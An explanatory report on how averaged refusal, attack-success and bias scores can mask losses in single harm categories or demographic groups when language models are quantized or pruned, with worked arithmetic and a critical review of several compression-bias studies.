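# How average safety scores can hide losses in particular harm categories when language models are compressed

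## Compressed models and how their safety is scored

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and a program combines them with the incoming text to compute each next word of a reply. Developers usually publish the weights at 16 bits each, so the files are large. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized chat model from Meta that Kurt (2026) tested in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, takes up about 16 gigabytes. A model with 175 billion weights needs 350 gigabytes, and Lin, Tang and colleagues note in *AWQ* (2023) that even Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, has only 192 gigabytes of memory.

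Compression makes a language model fit in less memory. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning removes some of the weights. In this report, "the original" means the model before compression, usually at 16-bit precision, and a "build" means a compressed copy made with a particular method, format and bit width.

### Who makes the copies, and who tests them

People who run a model on their own machine rarely compress it themselves. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) describes the usual route, in which a developer releases the weights, a volunteer or the operator of a download site converts them to a smaller format, and users download the conversion. GGUF is a popular format for local use. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of GGUF files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The 198 that contained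 model files came from 61 publishers, and Liu and Tsai write that the party that quantizes a model is usually not the one that trained it.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, traced downloads from Hugging Face and found that, among the most popular models, the quantized share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Three organisations that specialise in repackaging other people's models together accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. These shares include image and speech models, so the figures for chat models alone could differ.

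Developers run their safety tests on the original model, before compression. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, says that the chat models on phones and laptops are mostly 4-bit copies, and that people usually check only their capability. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, similarly says that people check quality first and safety later, if at all. Both describe common practice without counting cases. Patodiya did examine download pages and file metadata, and found no record of even a basic test that the file works, but that audit did not cover safety tests.

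According to *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), the descriptions that publishers attach to quantized models often extend the description of the original. A reader may well find the original's safety figures above a download link for a file that nobody tested. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a template that requires publishers to repeat the safety evaluation after any significant modification. Research on compressed models is, in effect, trying to settle whether rounding to 4 bits is a significant modification.

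### Rounding a few weights to 4 bits

Four bits can distinguish 16 values. One of the simplest 4-bit formats, Q4_0, comes from llama.cpp, the open-source program behind the GGUF format, and Kurt sets out its arithmetic. The format divides the weights into blocks of 32. For each block it stores one scale, *s*, and for each weight *w* it stores a whole number *q* between −8 and 7:

*q* = round(*w* / *s*), and the restored weight is *s* × *q*.

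Take five weights from such a block, and a scale of 0.1, which puts the largest of them exactly on 7.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| −0.56 | −5.6 | −6 | −0.60 | −0.04 |

Each error here is at most half a step, or 0.05. But a model multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products, so the errors add up too. If all five inputs equal 1, the original weights give −0.01 and the restored weights give −0.10. A reply depends on billions of such operations, and compression slightly changes the results of most of them.

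The step size depends on the largest weight in the block. If one of the other 27 weights had been 2.1, the scale would have had to be 0.3, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would have rounded to zero. This is why small blocks, each with its own scale, tend to preserve a model better than large ones. Using more bits also reduces the error. In the standard approximation that Kurt gives, each extra bit cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter, so 8-bit rounding has an error variance nearly 300 times smaller than 4-bit rounding over the same range.

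### The main methods and formats

The table uses **round-to-nearest**, which rounds every weight to its closest available value, regardless of its role in the model. The better-known methods differ by first running some sample text through the model to see which errors matter.

**GPTQ** rounds the weights in sequence and, after each one, adjusts the weights not yet rounded to offset the error. It chooses the adjustments to keep each layer's output on the sample text as close as possible to the original output (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, *GPTQ*, 2022). In the table, suppose that the inputs to the third and fourth weights are always equal. Rounding the third weight from 0.12 down to 0.10 loses 0.02, so GPTQ adds 0.02 to the fourth weight, raising it from 0.04 to 0.06, which rounds up to 0.10. The two rounded weights then sum to 0.20, which is closer to the original sum of 0.16 than the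 0.10 that results from rounding each weight separately.

**AWQ**, a method by Lin and colleagues, finds the weights that receive the largest inputs. It multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor to compensate. For example, a weight of 0.04 would normally round to 0, an error of 0.04. Doubling it gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.10, and with the input halved it acts as a weight of 0.05, so the error falls to 0.01.

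**GGUF** is a file format that can hold weights at many precisions, and names such as Q4_K_M describe how the weights are stored. The 4 is the nominal bit width, the K marks a family of formats that group small blocks into larger ones of 256 weights, and the M stands for medium, between a smaller and a larger variant. *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) explains that Q4_K_M keeps most of the model at 4 bits and some key parts at 6. Kurt's Q4_K_M file was 69% smaller than the 16-bit one, or about 4.9 bits per weight. A publisher can also supply an importance matrix, which records how strongly different inputs activate on a sample text. llama.cpp uses it to decide which rounding errors to keep small.

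Two compressed files of a model can have the same label but be built differently. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one publisher's Q4_K_M file of Granite, an IBM model, with the standard recipe, and only 263 of its 363 weight arrays matched. The publisher had given the attention layers extra bits.

**Quantization of stored attention values** uses fewer bits for a model's intermediate results and leaves its weights unchanged. While generating text, the model stores these results, called keys and values, for every earlier token (a word or part of one) to avoid recomputing them. The memory this takes grows with the length of the text. For Llama-3-70B at 16 bits, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives a figure of 42 gigabytes for a single text of 128,000 tokens. *OneComp* (2026) notes that storing the values with fewer bits reduces this memory almost in proportion.

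**Pruning** deletes parts of the trained network. It may set individual weights to zero or remove whole neurons or layers, and some developers retrain the model afterwards to recover lost performance.

### From a prompt to a rate

Suppose a test suite contains the request "Write a program that copies the saved passwords from someone's browser", filed under cyber. A tester sends it to the original model and the compressed one with identical settings. Kaya, for instance, has each model always pick its most likely next token and stops every reply after 128 tokens. A judge then labels each reply. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a simple rule that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that".

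Kaya's main judge is a language model that is given both the request and the full reply, and it labels the reply as complying, partly complying, not complying, or incoherent. Kadadekar's judge uses only two labels, refusal and compliance. Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta built to screen conversations, instead labels a reply as safe or unsafe. This differs from measuring compliance, because a reply can fully comply with a mildly worded request and still be safe. Judges also make mistakes, which matter more when the differences being measured are small.

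The **refusal rate** is the share of harmful requests labelled as refused. If the original refuses 170 of 200 requests and the build refuses 168, their rates are 85% and 84%. The shift, meaning the build's rate minus the original's on the same prompts, is −1 percentage point. Two changed labels could produce this shift, but so could twelve, if the build fulfils 7 requests that the original refused and refuses 5 that the original fulfilled. The churn, the share of prompts whose label differs in either direction, is then 12 in 200, or 6%.

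**Attack success rate** looks at the same behaviour from the attacker's side. It is the share of attack prompts to which the model gives what the attacker wanted, so a lower figure is better. The prompts are often jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in a role-play or some pretext to get past a refusal. In another kind of attack the tester writes the first few words of a compliant reply and lets the model carry on from there. (A judge that searches for refusal phrases is of little use in that case, since the tester has already filled in the place where a refusal would normally appear.)

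With only two labels, attack success rate is 100% minus the refusal rate on the same prompts. This doesn't hold with four labels, because a badly damaged build that produces gibberish neither refuses nor helps, so both of its rates fall. The attack success rate also depends on how partial compliance is counted. Kaya counts it as fulfilling the request, and a tester who counted only full compliance would get a lower rate from the same labels.

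A model that declines everything would score perfectly on refusing harmful requests, so a safety evaluation also needs to measure **over-refusal**, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Useful test prompts for this sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes how such superficially harmful wording can trigger needless refusals. Kaya uses the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, a test set built for this purpose, along with 210 harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks. If a compressed model refuses more harmful requests than its original, it may only have become more reluctant in general, and a higher over-refusal rate would show this.

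A **bias score** measures whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes about a group of people. Items in BBQ, a widely used question set that is also part of Kadadekar's battery, describe a short scene with two people from different groups, followed by a question such as which of them was bad with computers. In many items, the scene doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it can't be known. The simplest score is the share of questions on which the model picks the stereotyped answer. Other scores subtract the number of answers that go against the stereotype from the number that follow it, so zero means the two are balanced. A model can reach zero either by rarely guessing or by guessing equally often in both directions. These tests contain no harmful requests, so a bias score can't be used to measure refusal.

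### Harm categories and the two averages

Test suites sort their harmful prompts into harm categories, such as cyber, self-harm or hate. The suite's designers categorize each prompt before any model replies, so its category is the same for the original model and every compressed build. Categories vary between suites, so a request for malware might fall under cyber in one and illegal activity in another. Bias tests similarly label each question by demographic group, using categories such as age, religion and disability.

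To get from many categories to an aggregate score, testers mostly use one of two averages. The first pools all the prompts and takes one rate over the lot, so each category counts in proportion to its number of prompts. The second works out a rate for each category and then averages those rates with equal weight. With *n* prompts and a refusal rate of *r* in each of *K* categories:

average over prompts = (*n*₁*r*₁ + … + *n*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₖ)

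average over categories = (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ) / *K*

The choice can matter a good deal. Here is an invented suite of 1,000 prompts.

| Category | Prompts | Refusal rate | Weight in average over prompts | Weight in average over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 700 | 95% | 70% | 33.3% |
| Hate | 200 | 90% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Cyber | 100 | 70% | 10% | 33.3% |
| **Aggregate score** | 1,000 | | **91.5%** | **85%** |

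The same replies and labels give 91.5% or 85% depending on the average used, and researchers do not always specify which one they report. Neither is the correct one, because the average over prompts depends on how many examples of each harm the suite's designers wrote, and the average over categories depends on how they divided harms into categories. Splitting fraud into two categories, for example, would raise its share of the total weight from a third to half.

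Suppose a tester runs a build through this suite and its aggregate score matches the original's. Whichever average the tester used, the changes in the category scores, each multiplied by its category's weight, must add up to zero. The tester still can't tell whether the score for cyber, or for any other single category, has fallen, because gains in other categories can offset a loss in one.

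## How an average can stay level while one category gets worse

The average over prompts and the average over categories are both weighted sums of the category refusal rates, with weights that add up to 1. Write *w* for a category's weight, *r* for the original's refusal rate in it and *r*′ for the build's. With *K* categories, either average is then:

original: *A* = *w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

build: *A*′ = *w*₁*r*′₁ + … + *w*ₖ*r*′ₖ

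If both models answer the same prompts, the weights are the same in both lines, and subtracting the first from the second gives

*A*′ − *A* = *w*₁(*r*′₁ − *r*₁) + … + *w*ₖ(*r*′ₖ − *r*ₖ)

The change in the average is the sum of each category's change in score multiplied by its weight. A large loss in one category can leave the average almost unchanged for two reasons. The category may have a small weight, so that even a large fall moves the average only slightly (dilution), or gains in other categories may offset the fall (cancellation).

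### A 30-point loss in cyber refusals

A suite might have 1,000 harmful prompts in 12 categories, with 40 prompts in cyber. The original model refuses 38 of the 40 (95%), the compressed build refuses 26 (65%), and refusal rates in the other categories stay the same. Cyber makes up 4% of the prompts, so the average over prompts drops by 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 points. It is one of 12 categories, so the average over categories drops by 30 / 12 = 2.5 points. Because of this dilution, the build would pass a release rule that tolerated a 3-point drop in either average.

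Now suppose the build also refuses 12 more of the other 960 prompts than the original did. The refusal rate on those prompts rises by only 1.25 points, but this cancels the loss in cyber, so the average over prompts does not change. Whether the average over categories changes depends on which categories the 12 extra refusals fall in.

| Where the 12 extra refusals fall | Shift in that category | Change in average over prompts | Change in average over categories |
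|---|---|---|---|
| No extra refusals | | −1.2 | −2.5 |
| One category of 240 prompts | +5 | 0 | −2.08 |
| One category of 80 prompts | +15 | 0 | −1.25 |
| One category of 40 prompts | +30 | 0 | 0 |

Equal weights make a small category more visible, but they don't prevent cancellation, and neither would any other fixed set of weights.

Both patterns turn up in measurements of social bias. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) reports that results for men and women shifted in opposite directions, by about 6 and 4 points, while the overall change was near zero. It also reports that stereotyped answers fell by 53.1 points for secretaries but only 2.2 points overall.

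The same arithmetic applies when a tester averages over models instead of categories. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the over-refusal rate on XSTest, pooled over several small models, barely changed, from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% at 4 bits. But over-refusal rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model of the same family, so the pooled figure is of little use to someone who runs only one of them.

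### Where the concern arose

Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 copies of a classifier at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from random variation between training runs. Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but in 170 classes the change in accuracy differed significantly from the overall change. The count was 637 classes at 90% pruning, and 119 and 144 for two kinds of 8-bit quantization.

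The test has a 5% threshold, so chance alone would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes. The 58 classes it flagged for rounding to 16 bits are therefore weak evidence of any effect, but 170 is far more than chance would produce. Some classes gained relative to the average and others lost, and the average loss was much larger than the average gain. The images on which pruned and unpruned models disagreed also tended to be difficult. Participants in an 85-person study judged that about 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the apparent losses involve images with no clear right answer.

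Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, then looked at demographic groups. They trained a classifier to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Removing 95% of its weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the false positive rate, the share of non-blond people labelled blond, rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women relative to their starting rates. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women, and the paper links the larger increase for men to this rarity.

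The relative figures make the effect sound larger than it was. The false positive rate for men started at 0.93%, so a 49.54% increase adds less than half a percentage point. The false negative rate instead rose more for women, by 40.30% in relative terms, compared with 8.41% for men. The overall error rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups, 24.49% for men and 24.67% for women, so a tester who split the results by gender but not by type of error would have concluded that pruning affected men and women equally.

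### When dropped replies change the mix

The identity holds only if each category has the same weight in both models' averages. Testers can break this condition without noticing. A heavily compressed model sometimes produces gibberish, and testers might reasonably drop unreadable replies before computing a refusal rate. If the gibberish is concentrated in one category, that category then counts for less in the compressed model's average than in the original's.

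In the invented results below, the build gives unreadable replies to 200 of the 500 cyber prompts, and the tester drops those replies. The share of unreadable replies is unrealistically high, to keep the numbers round.

| Category | Original: refused / scored | Rate | Build: refused / scored | Rate | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 450 / 500 | 90% | 435 / 500 | 87% | −3 |
| Cyber | 300 / 500 | 60% | 165 / 300 | 55% | −5 |
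| **All prompts** | 750 / 1,000 | **75%** | 600 / 800 | **75%** | **0** |

The refusal rate falls in both categories, and yet the average stays at 75%. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds inside every subgroup vanishes or reverses in the combined data. The cause is that fraud, where both models refuse more often, makes up half of the original's scored replies but 62.5% of the build's. To see how much each part contributes, write *w*′ for the build's weights and split the change in two:

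*A*′ − *A* = sum of *w*(*r*′ − *r*) + sum of (*w*′ − *w*)*r*′

The first sum is the effect of the changes in the rates, with the mix held fixed: 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × (−5) = −4 points. The second is the effect of the change in mix, which exactly offsets the first: 0.125 × 87 − 0.125 × 55 = +4 points.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) cites simulations in which random tables produced a reversal at most about 3% of the time. But a change of mix can mislead without causing a reversal. If it had added 2 points here instead of 4, the average would have shown half the true loss.

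According to the same entry, the paradox cannot occur when the weights are identical. One way to make them equal is to compare the models only on prompts that both answered readably, but this leaves out the 200 broken replies. A better option is to keep every prompt in the denominator and label unreadable replies separately. The results then show that the build refuses 60% of the 1,000 prompts and gives gibberish on 20%.

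Keeping the gibberish without a separate label causes a different error. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found that automatic classifiers tend to label broken English as harmless. In one heavily pruned model, the scores for toxicity and for disrespect towards groups dropped close to zero because the output was no longer language.

A filter can remove far more replies about one group than about another. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined the common practice of removing refusals before a bias test. They gave three 4-bit models prompts about Americans and North Koreans, and only Llama 3.1 8B refused any. In one set of prompts, about how the model would feel in various social situations, it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Half the prompts in that set were about Americans, but after the refusals were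 removed, 70% of the model's replies were. In another set, which asked what action to take, 27 of its 29 remaining replies were about Americans.

A filter that recognised only the straight apostrophe in "can't" missed 20 refusals in the second set, all of them about North Koreans, which lowered the measured ratio between the two refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15. This shows that testers need to publish how many replies a filter removed from each group. Kashif and colleagues did not test the uncompressed originals, so their results don't show that compression caused the uneven refusals.

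Some scoring formulas change the mix of answers counted, even without a filter. For BBQ questions in which the scene contains the answer, Xu and colleagues divide the number of stereotyped answers by the number of answers that pick either person, leaving out "unknown". Suppose that on 100 such questions the original model gives 30 stereotyped answers, 60 against the stereotype and 10 "unknown", for a score of 30/90, or 33%. If the compressed build gives 30, 30 and 40, its score rises to 50%, although the number of stereotyped answers is unchanged.

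### Composites of unlike measures

Some evaluations average different kinds of measure, such as refusal, truthfulness and bias, into a single safety score. The score is still a weighted average of its parts, but the weights no longer come from counting prompts or categories. They determine, for example, how many points of truthfulness make up for one point of refusal, and nothing in the data establishes what that number should be.

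If compression lowers a model's refusal rate from 90% to 80% and raises its truthfulness score from 50% to 60%, the simple average of the two stays at 70%. If each truthfulness question has two options, random guessing earns 50%, so a tester might reasonably rescale the score to make guessing count as 0 and a perfect result as 100. Truthfulness then rises from 0 to 20 and the average rises from 45 to 50, so the same replies now make the compressed model look safer than the original.

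Changes in a composite are also more likely to cancel out when a single cause pushes the score's parts in opposite directions. For example, a score might average the refusal rate on harmful prompts with the compliance rate on harmless ones. If compression makes a model more willing to answer, the refusal rate might fall from 90% to 80% while the compliance rate rises from 80% to 90%, leaving the average at 85%. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that heavy pruning lowered toxicity scores as the text became incoherent, while bias on BBQ rose. For this reason, they object to averaging different bias and toxicity datasets into a single score.

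Kadadekar reports refusal, truthfulness, bias and jailbreak results separately, and also warns against pooling results across models. For each of 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Kadadekar calls this Simpson's paradox, though the strict form of the paradox requires the correlation to have the same sign in every model and the opposite sign in the pooled data. Either way, a pooled correlation can have the opposite sign from the correlation in the model about to be released.

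### What a level average rules out

There are limits to how much an average can hide. If no category improves, every term in the identity is zero or negative, so no single term can be larger than the total. This gives a bound:

loss in a category ≤ loss in the average ÷ weight of the category

Suppose no category improves. If the average over 1,000 prompts drops by 0.5 points, cyber, with 40 of the prompts, can have lost at most 12.5 points, and a category with 400 prompts at most 1.25. If the average does not drop, no category has gotten worse.

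The bound holds only if no category improved, which a tester who sees only the average cannot know. If every other category may have gained up to *g* points, the largest possible loss in a category of weight *w* is (loss in the average + (1 − *w*) × *g*) ÷ *w*. With a level average and gains of up to 1 point in the other categories, cyber, which has a weight of 0.04, could have lost as many as 0.96 ÷ 0.04 = 24 points.

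However, the build can add a refusal only on a prompt that the original fulfilled. If the original already refused 955 of the 960 prompts outside cyber, at most 5 new refusals can offset the 12 lost ones, and the average over prompts must fall by at least 0.7 points. New refusals can therefore offset few losses in a suite of plain harmful requests that the original nearly always refuses, but many more in a suite of jailbreaks that succeed half the time.

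If a report gives the churn as well as the average, readers can work out the largest possible loss in any one category without assuming anything about the others. When the average over prompts is level, the build has lost as many refusals as it has gained, so the lost refusals are half of the changed labels. In the cyber example, 24 labels changed, a churn of 2.4%, so the build lost 12 refusals. Cyber has 40 prompts, so its refusal rate could have fallen by at most 12 of 40, or 30 percentage points. It fell by that full amount because all 12 lost refusals were in cyber.

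Real churn is often too high for the bound to help. Kaya compared three models with their 8-bit builds, in a test that began each reply with a few compliant words written by the tester. Between 3.0% and 10.1% of the labels changed, although no refusal rate shifted by more than the margin of error. In a suite of 1,000 prompts with a level average, 10% churn means 50 lost refusals, which is more than the 40 prompts in cyber. The bound then can't rule out the loss of every refusal in cyber, so the tester has to look at the cyber score itself, which carries a good deal of random error with so few prompts.

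### When an average is the right summary

An average describes a model well when its results are similar across categories. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly performance was spread over the subject areas of 19 benchmarks, using models from five families. Removing questions from overrepresented areas hardly changed the average on the most even benchmarks, but changed it substantially on uneven ones. Compression can make results uneven even if the original model's were not. If the original refuses 95% of prompts in all 12 categories, the build that falls to 65% in cyber could still match its average through gains in the other categories.

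If compression shifts every category by about the same amount, the average measures that shift better than a single category's score, because it draws on 1,000 prompts, while the cyber category has only 40. The average also helps developers reject bad builds quickly. If a build's average refusal rate has dropped by 20 points, a developer can discard it without checking each category. Only builds that pass this first check need a breakdown by category.

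An average can also be the right measure when a developer wants to know how many harmful requests a model will fulfil in total. The weights then have to match the requests the model will receive, and the harms have to be similar enough in severity for a refusal in one category to make up for a compliance in another. A test suite's weights rarely come from real use. In the example with 12 lost and 12 gained refusals, suppose that cyber makes up 20% of the harmful requests users send, and that the mix of the other categories matches the suite. The refusal rate then changes by 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 1.25 = −5 percentage points, even though it did not change on the test suite.

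## Experiments on social bias by demographic group

Researchers have looked for hidden losses in compressed language models mostly by testing social bias, because bias datasets are large and often label every question by demographic group. The largest of these experiments, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), compared 50 quantized versions with their original models on 13 bias datasets containing 85,823 questions.

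### Paired answers from 50 builds

The experiments used ten chat models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights: three Llama models, Ministral 8B and six Qwen models. Each model had five compressed versions. Two used round-to-nearest, one at 8 bits and the other at 4. One used GPTQ and another used AWQ, both at 4 bits. The fifth combined 4-bit rounding with SmoothQuant, which evens out extreme input values before rounding.

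For the nine datasets that offer a fixed list of answers, Hua and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each option, adjusted it for the option's length, and took the most probable option as the model's answer instead of having it write a reply. Both models therefore answer every question, and no filter can drop replies and change the mix. In the other four datasets, the models wrote free text, which Llama Guard 3 labelled safe or unsafe.

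The experiments used a permutation test to find which changes in a bias score were larger than chance would produce. If compression made no difference, it wouldn't matter which answer in a pair came from the original model and which from the compressed one. The test therefore swaps the two answers in randomly chosen pairs and recalculates the change in the score. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the real change counts as significant if few of the shuffled changes are as large.

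They ran this test for each build and dataset, and separately for each social axis, such as age or religion, where the dataset allowed it. Of all the changes, 17.8% were significant, or 11.4% after correcting for the number of tests. Significant changes increased bias about as often as they reduced it. They affected 2% of scores in the 8-bit builds and between 9% and 13% in the four kinds of 4-bit build. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

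Many individual answers changed even where the score did not change significantly. The share of answers that flipped between biased and unbiased was 13–14% on BBQ and on a test in which the model pairs words with social groups, and 21% on FMT10K, a set of multi-turn conversations. Many of the scores covered only one social axis, so splitting a bias test into age, gender and religion may still not show what has changed.

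The 21% is less certain than the other two figures because it depends on Llama Guard. A graduate student checked 400 of its labels from the other three open-ended datasets. Where Llama Guard's labels showed a reply changing between safe and unsafe, the student agreed 85–90% of the time on one dataset but only 40–55% on the other two. The check did not cover FMT10K, so the true share of changed replies there could be well below 21%.

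The BBQ figure does not depend on a judge. When answers were scored by probability, the models assigned almost no probability to "unknown", the correct option, and typically split the rest about evenly between the two people in the scene. Many of the flips were therefore switches between two people the model had rated about equally likely. Hua and colleagues found that uncertain answers flip far more often than confident ones.

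### Shifts for single groups

Hua and colleagues also calculated a shift in percentage points for each group in BBQ, which is the share of answers that became biased minus the share that became unbiased. A positive shift means more bias. They highlight two groups, short people and men, and pool the builds in three ways.

| Builds included | "Short" | "Male" |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 builds | −1.1 | +1.6 |
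| The five builds of Qwen 2.5 14B | −10.3 | +7 |
| One build | −14.1 (Qwen 2.5 14B, GPTQ) | +18.6 (Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 4-bit rounding) |

The pooled shifts in the first row are small because gains in some models offset losses in others. The second row is the best evidence that an average can hide a loss for one group, because compressing the same model reduced bias against one group and increased it against another.

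However, the paper overstates how much the change in bias can differ between two groups. It describes changes from −14% to +18.6% "within the same model", and a spread of up to 33 percentage points. These extremes come from different models, one of which has 28 times as many weights as the other. The appendix supports a smaller spread of about 21 points within one model. Across the five builds of Qwen 2.5 14B, bias fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 11.0 points for Nigerians.

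The 18.6-point loss for men is also a poor example of a loss hidden by averaging, because bias against women rose by 17.0 points in the same build. A tester who counted biased answers across both genders would have seen a large increase.

Picking the extremes from so many builds and groups also exaggerates the typical effect. BBQ has only 64 questions about short people, so a 14.1-point improvement is a net change of nine answers. Across the Qwen 2.5 14B builds, 26% of the answers about this group flipped, or about 17 per build. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a net change of nine or more would occur about one time in 20. Hua and colleagues had 50 builds and many groups to choose from, so some results of this size would occur by chance. The loss for men is much harder to attribute to chance, because it is based on 732 questions and its 95% interval runs from 15.4 to 22.1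 points.

The paper's appendix reports even larger shifts than its abstract. In an AWQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, bias against pansexual people fell by 28.6 points, but this result comes from only 32 questions and has an interval from 9 to 47. On FMT10K, unsafe replies about the same group fell by 53 points in one build of Ministral 8B and rose by 61 in one of Llama 3.2 1B, while the shift over all 50 builds was −0.2. Both shifts are too large to be sampling noise, but they depend on Llama Guard's labels, which Hua and colleagues did not check by hand on this dataset. Other rows are unusable. For Asian people in the BiasLens-GenWhy dataset, the appendix lists 60 questions, but one interval runs from −100 to +100, which is far too wide for 60 replies.

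### A study that found mostly level gaps

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and two reasoning models for bias by gender, race and religion. They used seven quantized versions of each model, ranging from 8-bit to 3-bit, some of which quantized the activations as well as the weights.

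In these experiments, quantization often increased stereotyping in generated answers, but mostly to a similar degree for different groups. For example, on WinoBias, which tests whether a model can work out which person a pronoun refers to, the gap in accuracy between male and female pronouns generally changed by less than 3 points. Toxicity fell sharply in many builds, by as much as 64 points in one build of Llama, but the differences between groups rarely changed by more than 5 points.

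However, on BBQ questions where the right answer is "unknown", bias rose for religion in all four models, and for gender in the two that did not write out their reasoning. Llama's overall bias score on these questions (zero is ideal) rose from 3.8 to 7.0 with 4-bit AWQ and to 13.0 with 3-bit AWQ. Qwen's stayed between 1.6 and 3.0 in every build.

Another exception came from a test in which the model guesses from a personal profile whether someone has a high income. The rates at which the original Llama predicted a high income for men and for women differed by 6.1 percentage points. The gap was 13.8 points in the 8-bit GPTQ build but only 0.2 in the 4-bit one. If rounding error steadily made the model less fair, the 4-bit build should have had the larger gap, because rounding error is far larger at 4 bits than at 8. The test has only 200 prompts, and Marcuzzi and colleagues ran it once.

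Hua and colleagues report double-digit shifts for some groups, while Marcuzzi and colleagues find gaps that barely move, even though some of their results come from the same model. The two studies mostly summarise different things. Hua and colleagues looked at many narrow groups, some with only a few dozen questions, and highlighted the largest shifts. Marcuzzi and colleagues looked at three broad categories and described the general pattern. When Hua and colleagues pool all their builds, the shift for men is 1.6 points, which would fit that pattern. A developer releasing one particular build cannot infer its behaviour from either a typical effect or an extreme one.

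Marcuzzi and colleagues' evidence that the gaps stayed level also has weaknesses. Gaps can widen without changing the order of the categories from most to least biased, yet they cite the fact that this order rarely changed after quantization. For example, if the scores for religion, race and gender went from 10, 5 and 2 to 15, 5 and 2, the order would be the same but religion would be much worse. They also removed empty and refused answers before scoring, which can change the mix of questions, and they report that quantization made models fail to answer more often. For WinoBias, they warn that the combined figures may hide differences. When they separated sentences that fit a stereotype from sentences that contradict it, the disparity between men and women increased slightly in the two Llama-based models.

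### When most changes go in one direction

Gains can offset losses only if answers change in both directions. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) reports a case where most changes went in the same direction. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits on 12,148 BBQ questions whose correct answer was "unknown". The questions covered five categories: age, gender identity, race, religion and socioeconomic status. Each model answered every question five times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

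The researchers then selected the questions on which the original model never gave the stereotyped answer in five attempts, and counted how many of these drew at least one stereotyped answer from the compressed build. For comparison, they measured perplexity, a standard check of how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better).

| Model | Newly stereotyped, 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Perplexity change, 3-bit |
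|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | +27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | +10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | +83.3% |

At 3 bits, a single stereotyped answer out of five is unlikely to explain many of these cases. The paper reports that the 3-bit build gave stereotyped answers 19.5% of the time across all the questions on which the original Phi-3.5-mini gave none. Only 21.1% of those questions were affected, so the build must have given the stereotyped answer to them in about nine attempts out of ten. The same calculation gives similar results for the other two models.

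The percentages in the table are gross losses, because a question that starts with no stereotyped answers can only get worse. Questions that the original model had answered with a stereotype tended to improve, but there were fewer of them, so the overall share of stereotyped answers still rose, from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits. Socioeconomic status had the largest increase, at 9.8 points, but in this experiment the average bias score was enough to show the damage without a breakdown by group.

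A tester who measured only perplexity could have missed the new stereotypes. At 3 bits, Mistral's perplexity rose much less than Qwen's, but Mistral developed new stereotypes on about three times the share of questions. Rath and Maliakkal slightly exaggerate this contrast between perplexity and bias at 4 bits. They write in their abstract that perplexity rose by less than 3% in all three models, but their table lists increases of 2.8% for Mistral, 4.0% for Qwen and 10.5% for Phi.

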